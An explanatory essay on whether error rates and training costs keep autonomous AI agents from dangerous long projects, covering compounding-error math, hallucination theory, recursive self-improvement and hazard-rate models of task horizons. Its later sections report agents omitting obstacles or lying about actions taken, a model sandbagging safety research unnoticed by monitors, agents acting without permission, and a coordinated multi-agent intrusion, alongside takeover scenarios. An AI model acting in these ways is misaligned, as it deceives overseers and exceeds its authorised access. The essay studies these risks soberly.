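# How errors and training costs limit autonomous AI, and whether error-prone agents could still be dangerous

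## The argument that errors and training costs limit autonomous AI

An AI agent is a language model that acts through ordinary software, which runs it in a loop. The model produces an instruction, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which produces the next instruction. Agents can work this way for hours or days without rest, but they also state falsehoods with confidence, misjudge their situation and make mistakes that no competent person would make.

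Some people find those mistakes reassuring. They argue that accumulated errors would make a long operation fail, and that an AI could escape this limit only by training a better model, which takes the capital of a frontier laboratory (one of the few companies that build the most capable models). If they are right, today's agents can do only limited harm on their own. Researchers disagree about nearly every step of this argument.

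### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that computes what is likely to come next in a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across a vast body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation more probable.

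A pretrained model can plausibly continue almost any text, but it is not yet very good at completing tasks. To train it to do so, developers rely largely on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares the practice environments to video games that a model can play a huge number of times. Developers find these environments easiest to build for mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is usually easier than finding one.

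Running a finished model is called inference, and the model's weights normally stay fixed during it. An agent that makes a mistake will therefore usually have the same weights the next day, and anything it has learned since survives only as text, in the session record or in notes it can reread. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts about such gaps for *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*. Some thought AI could not match people across most mental work without "continual learning", meaning improvement that continues after a model's release.

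The model becomes an agent through its scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for instance to search the web or run code. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Karthik Vaidhyanathan, a software engineering researcher in Hyderabad, explains in The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine* that a conventional system could list the flights from Hyderabad to Bengaluru, while an agent could compare them, pick one and book it. How much damage a mistake does therefore depends partly on the permissions that people give the scaffold, such as whether an agent that drafts emails can also send them.

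### The premises

Set out in order, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Consequential projects take many steps.
2. Present models err often enough that long projects fail.
3. An AI could remove this limit only by becoming, or building, a better model.
4. That takes a frontier training run, the training of a model at or near the greatest scale anyone has reached, and only a few organisations can pay for one.
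5. So present models acting alone are a bounded danger.

The claim that consequential projects are long is empirical, but it depends on what counts as consequential. It is far more plausible for lasting, large-scale harm than for accidents and vandalism. An agent trying to keep control of other people's computers for months would have to break in, avoid detection, secure machines to run on and recover whenever the defenders responded, while deleting a company's database may take one command.

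The premise that models err too often for long projects is also empirical, and it has the most quantitative support. AISI describes how small errors in many sequential steps can compound into larger failures. It adds that models are often confidently wrong, which suggests a poor grasp of the extent of their own knowledge. The best-known mathematical version of the argument comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Let *e* be the probability that any one piece of generated text leaves the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and cannot be repaired, an answer of *n* pieces is correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 pieces is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 pieces is correct about once in 23,000 attempts.

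The algebra is undisputed, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, objects that it assumes errors are independent and cannot be repaired, and that only measurement can show whether this is true of real systems. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes the same objection, noting that models revise earlier mistakes as they go, so the chance of error can fall partway through a text. An agent that runs its own code and sees it crash can at least try to fix it. Researchers now measure the result directly as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

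The third premise, that only a better model would remove the limit, combines a technical point with an empirical assumption. The technical point is that an agent's weights do not improve through use. The assumption is that the limit cannot be removed without new weights. But a better scaffold, more compute for inference, or a second agent that checks the first one's work can each raise performance without training, so the premise holds only if these gains are too small to remove the limit.

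The fourth premise, on cost, concerns accounts and hardware, and it holds only for frontier models. Large models can already build smaller ones on their own, according to *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times. OpenAI's GPT-2 took 168 hours to train on 32 chips in 2019. The researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a chatbot about as capable in three hours on eight chips, and cut that to just over two hours with some months of effort. He then handed the job to an agent, which brought the time down to one hour and 39 minutes within a week. But an AI trying to overcome its own error rate needs a successor better than itself, and newer frontier models keep using more computing power than their predecessors despite gains in efficiency.

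Only the premises support the conclusion, if they support it at all, and two of its words limit its scope. "Present" restricts it to current models, so it has to be reassessed with each new release. "Alone" means it does not cover an agent that has human accomplices, thousands of copies of itself, or the use of a company's data centre.

### Recursive self-improvement

The third and fourth premises, on the need for a better model and the cost of one, challenge the idea of an "intelligence explosion." In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, setting off an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. His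 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine soon.

Recursive self-improvement is the current name for AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Some companies apply the term to any use of AI to improve models, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous loop, according to the Associated Press article *What is recursive self-improvement?* (Fortune, 2026). Under the looser definition, the process began years ago, when engineers started using one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the strict definition. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a system that could design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously", "given enough compute", meaning enough computer processing. The argument from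 training costs depends on that condition about compute.

Even a fully autonomous loop of AI self-improvement would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says that each generation would also have to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop would have to keep running without losing efficiency to friction. A system that met neither condition would still improve, but perhaps slowly enough for people to follow.

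### Many agents where one would fail

One main challenge to the argument is that many agents can succeed where one would probably fail, even if error rates stay the same. Once a model has been trained, running another copy requires only more inference. If an agent has a 1% chance of completing some harmful project and 300 agents attempt it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. In August 2026, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made this point about security, saying that an attacker "only needs to be successful once", while the defender has to succeed every time (Egan 2026, *Godfather of AI*, CNN). Agents can also split a long project into short pieces and check one another's results, so no single agent has to complete every step.

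This calculation could easily be wrong, though, because copies of one model have the same weights and may well fail at the same step, which would make 300 attempts worth little more than one. A failed attempt can also alert the defenders. Lambert sees a similar limit in research, where thousands of agents draw on the same distribution of ideas and each additional agent contributes less. Still, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents have already coordinated with one another and broken into another firm's systems, in the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026.

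### An AI that already has the capital

The other main challenge is that an agent may not have to raise the money for frontier training itself, even though that training is extremely expensive. An agent loose on the internet would have to find the capital, but one working inside a frontier laboratory would already be where the chips, data and budget are.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, base most of their argument on a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce and that workforce produces better systems. The improvements they have in mind are in software, so the loop would not require new chip factories. They estimate that once AI systems do research at expert level, at running costs like today's, a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of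 top human researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ.

The company would supply the compute for this because it wanted the better model, so the AI would not have to seize anything. Chan and colleagues worry that people would have fewer chances to notice faults if they took less part in the research, and that a system whose aims differed from its developers' could "poison" the development of its successors. They also grant that the loop might stall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between the compute used for the training run, for experiments and for running AI researchers, and treats a shortage of any of the three as a possible bottleneck. A laboratory has a limited amount of each and must also serve customers with the same chips.

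One reply in defense of the original argument is that an AI can operate inside a company without controlling its budget. Lambert expects people to keep deciding who gets resources, and thinks it unlikely that a company would set aside billions of dollars of research compute for AI models to run experiments from end to end. On this view, the cost of training protects people indirectly, because managers watch anything so expensive. They may not watch closely, however. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were running on a frontier laboratory's own account.

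### Who accepts it and who rejects it

Few writers defend every step of the argument. More often they defend one step and treat it as sufficient. Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, argues that AI depends on people around the clock for electricity, hardware and maintenance, and that people can switch it off. *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a Live Science opinion article by a physicist turned AI researcher, combines that dependence with AI's errors, citing weak long-term planning and unreliable facts. Yet the researcher worries most about incomplete intelligences that pursue narrow objectives. Errors that would wreck an ambitious plan can do harm by themselves, and the argument does not rule that out.

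Other sceptics focus on self-improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the field. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects human bottlenecks to remain even after AI can do every task that people know how to specify, because the work between those tasks is hard to specify. He welcomes the bottlenecks as a means of control, and thinks control could break down if the loop of AI improving AI were fully closed. François Chollet, another AI researcher, has long argued that diminishing returns would prevent AI from rapidly advancing beyond human comprehension. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) contrasts his position with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer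 Yudkowsky's early case for an explosion.

Several people who build the systems take the other side. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic signed the paper by Chan and colleagues, as did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Clark sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a nearer-term warning that does not depend on AI creating a successor. In September, The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reported his warning that without more work on safeguards, a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. The same article cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, at levels too low to enable a loss of control.

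## Why models state falsehoods and make errors people would not

Some causes of model errors are much easier to remove than others. An agent that lacks a fact can often look it up, but search does little for an agent that miscounts the objects in a picture. An agent that reports unfinished work as finished may mislead the person who could have corrected the error.

The best-known mistake is hallucination, in which a model fluently and confidently states something that is false or has no basis. Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues (2025), three of the four at OpenAI, asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that such falsehoods begin in pretraining and survive later training because the usual tests reward guessing.

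### Why true training data can still lead to falsehoods

Training data contain many errors, and models repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that even if every training text were true, a model that had learned the statistics of those texts well would still produce falsehoods wherever it had no good way to tell true statements from false ones.

The proof cannot cover every model, because some never err. A program that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that only recites its training texts. But pretraining is meant to produce a model whose probabilities match those of the language in general, including sentences that were not in the training texts.

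Kalai and colleagues compare generating true statements with a job that looks easier, judging whether a given statement is true. They imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let *V* be the number of valid statements and *E* the number of plausible falsehoods. A probability above 1/*E* counts as the answer "true", and anything lower counts as "false". The share of falsehoods in the model's own output then obeys this inequality:

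falsehood rate ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it.

The inequality follows from the two ways a model can fail a quiz question. If it accepts a falsehood, it must have given that falsehood a probability above 1/*E*, so it will also generate it sometimes. The model can also reject a truth. Suppose that 10% of real text consists of true statements that the model rates below the threshold. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of its own output also falls below the threshold. Each true statement in that range has a very small probability, so if there are few of them, nearly all of that 10% is false. The inequality includes a factor of two because truths and falsehoods each make up half of the quiz.

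A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is about 0.5%. A well-calibrated model that gets 10% of such a quiz wrong must therefore state falsehoods at least 19% of the time.

Pretraining tends to make *δ* small because it adjusts the model to improve its score on the training objective. If too much or too little of the model's output lay above the threshold, scaling the probabilities of all those outputs by a common factor would improve that score.

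### Facts that appear only once

The quiz is harder for some facts than others. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, which appears in a great many texts. Another person's birthday may appear in only one obituary, and a model cannot work it out from patterns in other people's birthdays.

For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It uses how many things have been seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If a birdwatcher has counted 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

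The estimate gives a minimum error rate when applied to training data. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from that minimum. One is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. This correction is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learning method with an error rate close to the minimum, so the lower bound can't be much higher.

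The theorem assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to one another, as birthdays are. It applies much less to programming or mathematics, where a model can often work out an answer it never saw. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no notion of truth independent of the training data. In that version, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 proof avoids this problem by taking the set of errors as given.

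The proof also leaves open that a finished product can avoid hallucinating entirely. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that does so by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The bound allows this because the system is badly calibrated as measured by *δ*, which is possible once developers stop optimising only for text prediction. An agent with a search engine and a calculator has the tools for such a system, but it also has to decline to answer when they don't provide one.

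### Why grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers try to teach models to decline to answer when they don't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues think the scoring of the best-known tests works against this. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a falsehood, while a guess might earn a point.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and each can reliably answer 60 questions. On each of the other 40, a guess has a 25% chance of being right. One model guesses on all 40, while the other declines to answer them. The last column of the table shows their scores if each wrong answer loses three points.

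| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Without a penalty, the model that produced 30 falsehoods scores higher. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, a guess is worth making only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, because at exactly 75% the expected gain and the expected loss are both 0.75 points. More generally, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, so a developer who wanted 90% confidence would deduct nine points for each wrong answer.

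Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, where a model's software fix has to pass the project's tests. In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades answers on a scale, and its instructions suggest that an honest "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer containing falsehoods.

They propose that test designers state the confidence threshold in each question of the main tests, so that a model can adjust to it. They think a few separate hallucination tests would not be enough, because a model that declined to answer when unsure would still rank lower on all the other tests. The argument is convincing about which behaviour scores best, but it doesn't establish how much of any particular model's hallucination comes from grading. That would take an experiment that changed the scoring and kept the rest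 of the training the same.

### How a model comes to answer or decline

Researchers can partly observe this choice inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic sold at the time. Such work looks for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and for the circuits that connect them.

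Claude 3.5 Haiku declines unfamiliar questions by default. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes how circuits that respond to a "known entity" can override this default, sometimes wrongly. A name like Michael Jordan activates the known-entity features, which suppress the refusal and let the model answer. The model can err when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. The reviewer ht0324, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model lacks the details to answer correctly.

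This fits well with the statistical account. A model's familiarity with a person is a reasonable guide to whether it has the facts about them, but it fails for someone whose name appears often in the training data and whose birthday appears only once.

Later work suggests that the signal for "I don't know" also responds to things other than knowledge. In an August 2025 update on Anthropic's interpretability site, Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers reported that asking the model to play a child strengthened its "I don't know" features, even for a question it could normally answer. When they amplified a feature for children's speech and asked the model its age, it said it was five. A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" also affected the signal. Ferrando and colleagues found similar known-entity features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and confirmed their effect by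 altering them, though only in English.

These models are all small, and the largest models of 2026 may work differently. But if refusal depends on a circuit that developers can strengthen or weaken, they may be able to reduce hallucination without teaching the model new facts.

### Hallucination rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a test much like the one Kalai and colleagues ask for. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) asks difficult factual questions and penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. The net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The test also measures a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. A model that always guesses has a hallucination rate of 100%, however much it knows.

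At the launch in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By about April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at that point, 57%, but its net score was only 20, so it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 86%.

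GPT-6 Astra later scored 44. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and had the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded, 67%. By the same arithmetic, Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 24% of the questions, which gives a hallucination rate of a little over 70%. Both models had clearly improved in less than a year, but when Fable 5.1 lacked the right answer, it still usually gave a wrong one. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so newer results are not comparable with these.

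If Fable 5.1 had declined every question that it got wrong, its hallucination rate would have fallen to zero and its net score would have risen from 43 to 67, without any new knowledge. A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion weights, has the lowest rate on the test, 1%, because it declines nearly every question that it can't answer. That is a good policy for a reference service, but an agent on a long project often has to act before it can be sure, and it would get little done if it stopped at every doubt.

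Search tools can supply knowledge that a model lacks. A fact that appeared once in training may be easy to find on the web, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* also reports that search tools help on a factuality test from Google. Since AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall, an agent that can search should do better than the rates above suggest.

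How much search helps depends on the question. It can remove nearly all errors about an isolated fact that someone has published, but it doesn't reduce errors in counting letters. Kalai and colleagues add that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. Questions that involve images also remain hard, and accuracy on them was below 50% on Google's test.

### Failing at what people find easy

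Models can get a question wrong even when it contains all the information needed to answer it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time, although there is only one. Models process text in chunks called tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, so they don't receive the individual letters that a person sees. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. The extra computation during answering apparently made up for the awkward input.

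Unfamiliar wording can also cause errors. A model asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may answer wrongly because the question resembles a common one with a different answer. People misread trick questions too, but they rarely miscount the letters of a short word in front of them, as models can. How hard a task is for a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

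*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures such failures. Its Google authors first collected social media posts in which people showed leading models making elementary mistakes. They then wrote new questions that were simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. They kept a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed it at least once in four tries. The test has 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

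The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. All five reached 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, which suggests that they had the necessary abilities. But when Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right on every attempt at every variant in a family, the five averaged 86%, and the best reached 92%. Weaker models did far worse, and in one of them the gap between occasional and consistent success was 80 percentage points.

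These error rates do not carry over to ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions that models had already failed. They also gave the models no tools, so a model could not run a program to check its answer. Error rates are also falling quickly. Google reported in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that leading models had made significant progress over the previous six months, and it invited the public to send in everyday questions that models still get wrong.

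Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Other tests from late 2026 also found that models struggle with visual perception. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the first eight models tested all failed the same 16% of 2,876 visual questions in all three runs. For counting questions, the share was 62%. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first or tied for first in 14 of the 21 abilities tested, but no model scored above about 45% on recognising the content of text in images.

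Different models can fail in the same way. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgements about pictures, sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something the picture didn't show, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. On questions that at least five models failed, typically 80% of the failing models did so for the same reason. An agent checking another's work may therefore well miss the same visual clue, even if the two use models from different companies.

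But models do better than people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgements, such as how many things would be near an object after it moved. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, people were right 71% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 86%. People did especially badly when a movement changed which object was nearer to the viewer. They got 54% of those questions right, and all their wrong answers had been correct before the movement. The exact margins are uncertain because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, but the people's errors were not due to faults in the answer key.

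The argument about long projects depends a good deal on which tasks the weaknesses affect. An agent that breaks into computers works mainly with text, such as commands, code and logs, and can often test a result by running it. Mistakes about everyday objects, such as steaming mugs, would hinder it far less than an agent that had to run a warehouse by camera.

### False reports about the agent's own work

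An agent can also misreport what it has just done. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the company's safety document, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

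According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the omissions rose in two tests where an obstacle such as a missing file blocked the work. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so their conduct did not get worse in every respect. OpenAI also found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models can evidently report obstacles more often than they do by default.

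These omissions differ from the hallucinated birthday because the model had encountered the obstacle, and the omitted information was in its session record. Kalai and colleagues' explanation based on ignorance does not cover that, but their point about grading might. A test that only checks whether the software works gives no credit for an honest account of why it doesn't. If training uses similar scores, admitting failure earns a model little reward, and leaving it out may earn some from a grader that accepts the model's account without checking.

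OpenAI had already run into a more serious version of the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, and in September it cancelled the model's planned October release. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, Saachi Jain, who leads safety training at OpenAI, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was not honest about which actions it had performed. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the company had to weigh making a model more persistent on difficult tasks against preventing unauthorised behaviour.

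False reports do disproportionate damage because they make other errors harder to repair. A supervisor who reads that a job is finished has no reason to look for a missing file. A false entry in the agent's own notes can also mislead the agent days later.

An agent can also make the opposite error and report an obstacle that isn't there. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi recounts that OpenAI researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra doing this in work on AI safety. It abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created itself. The researchers then gave it matched coding tasks under two descriptions. It met about 16% of the hidden grading criteria when the tasks were described as AI capabilities research, and about 10% when they were described as safety research.

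Marcus Williams, who commented on the results, saw no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically. He suggested a simpler explanation, that it treats such tasks as suspect without openly refusing them. Either way, the behaviour is hard to detect, because in most of these sessions the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's automated monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

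## How errors add up over a long task

LeCun's formula gives an agent a *p*<sup>*n*</sup> chance of completing *n* steps, where *p* is its chance of getting a single step right. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would have about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. To complete 100 steps 99% of the time, it would have to be about 99.99% reliable at each step.

Solving the formula for *n* gives the longest task that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate *s*:

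*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

Compounding errors explain why agents fail at long projects, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that compounding also makes small improvements matter more than they seem to. An agent with 99% reliability per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% that rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,900. On a test of single steps, going from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one point and could easily look like stagnation, even though the agent can now complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

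### A constant risk of failure

Real projects don't divide neatly into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. His model assumes a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task, given that none has occurred so far.

Call the hazard rate *λ* per hour and cut a task of *t* hours into *n* equal slices. The agent gets through one slice with probability of about 1 − *λt*/*n*, and through all of them with probability (1 − *λt*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>. As the slices get thinner, this approaches *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>. The success rate reaches one half at *h* = ln 2/*λ*, which Ord calls the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. Written in terms of the half-life, the success rate is:

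*S*(*t*) = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

The half-life is the same as the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. However long the agent has worked without a fatal error, it is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first.

Ord fitted this curve to results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. METR had used a log-logistic curve, which has two adjustable numbers. The constant-hazard curve has only one, and it fitted roughly as well overall, though better for some agents than for others. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard would imply an 80% horizon of 19 minutes.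 METR's estimate was 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error.

This was suggestive evidence, and Ord presented it that way. He made no formal statistical comparison of the curves. The tasks all had automatic scoring and loose resource limits, and none involved other agents, so the pattern might not hold for messier work.

If the model is right, agents can be highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than their half-life. The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, the 90% horizon about a seventh, the 99% horizon about a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. An agent's half-life would have to double about six times before the agent could complete, with 99% reliability, tasks as long as those it now completes half the time.

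In the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord adds that, for a curve of any shape, halving the hazard throughout a task is the only way to double the time horizon at every success rate. METR had found that the 50% and 80% horizons were doubling at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days. This suggests that agents were improving by making fewer fatal errors at every stage of a task, rather than by becoming especially good at the later stages.

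### A risk that falls as the task goes on

People did not fit the constant-hazard model. In METR's data, they succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded at about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but he noted that averaging over people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

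Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use for risks that change over time. It adds a second adjustable number, the shape *κ*:

*S*(*t*) = 2<sup>−*x*</sup>, where *x* = (*t*/*h*)<sup>*κ*</sup>

A shape parameter of 1 gives Ord's curve. The hazard falls as the task goes on if the shape is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. With a shape of 0.6, the hazard drops by about 60% each time the amount of completed work grows tenfold.

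Hamilton found a shape parameter below 1 for every model, so the hazard fell as a task went on. The shape was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people, whose hazard therefore fell much more steeply. Larger models had a lower hazard overall, but he saw no sign that it fell faster over the course of a task. He warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the data were limited and the weaker models failed so early that there was little to fit.

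Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis soon afterwards, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The Weibull curve has an extra adjustable number, so it always fits at least as well as a constant-hazard curve, but Ord was persuaded because every model's shape parameter came out below 1, which means the hazard falls during a task. He did not think this settled what happens at the extremes. The Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve fit the data about equally well, yet the 99% horizon is about 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve. Hamilton also concluded that the question remained open. His comparison favoured the Weibull curve for seven models and METR's for another seven, and he estimated that telling the curves apart at very high reliability would take more than 10,000 tasks.

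The table shows how much this matters for an agent with a half-life of 27 hours. The Weibull shape of 0.6 is illustrative and is at the low end of Hamilton's range for leading models. The log-logistic curve takes its simplest form, 1/(1 + *t*/*h*).

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 270-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 0.1% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 6% |
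| Log-logistic | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 9% |

METR (2026) stresses that these time-horizon hours measure human labour, not how long an AI can work independently.

All three curves describe an agent that succeeds half the time at 27 hours, so a test using tasks of around that length could hardly distinguish them. A business that needs 99% reliability should prefer the constant hazard, under which the agent can work for 23 minutes at that level, compared with 1.4 minutes under the Weibull curve. The last column matters more for the argument about dangerous projects. If attempts were independent, an attacker who could tolerate failures would need an average of about 1,000 attempts to complete a 270-hour project under a constant hazard, but only about 16 under the Weibull curve. The claim that long operations almost always fail therefore depends heavily on a part of the curve for which there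 is little data.

### Whether any single task gets safer

The hazard can fall across a set of tasks even if it stays constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for a hard one. In the first hour, it fails on 30% of the tasks. Most of these failures are on hard tasks, so the remaining tasks are mostly easy, and the failure rate among them drops to 24% in the second hour, 19% in the third and 16% in the fourth. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

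Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that differences between tasks could account for the whole effect, because any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. The same curve can also come from tasks in which the hazard rises, so Hamilton's result is compatible with agents that become less reliable the longer they work.

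Running the same task more than once can help show whether an agent's hazard, its risk of failing at each moment, changes during the task. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed at a one-hour task twice as to complete a similar two-hour task, because both involve two hours of the same risk. Succeeding twice is less likely than completing the two-hour task if the hazard falls over time, since each attempt includes the risky beginning, and more likely if the hazard rises.

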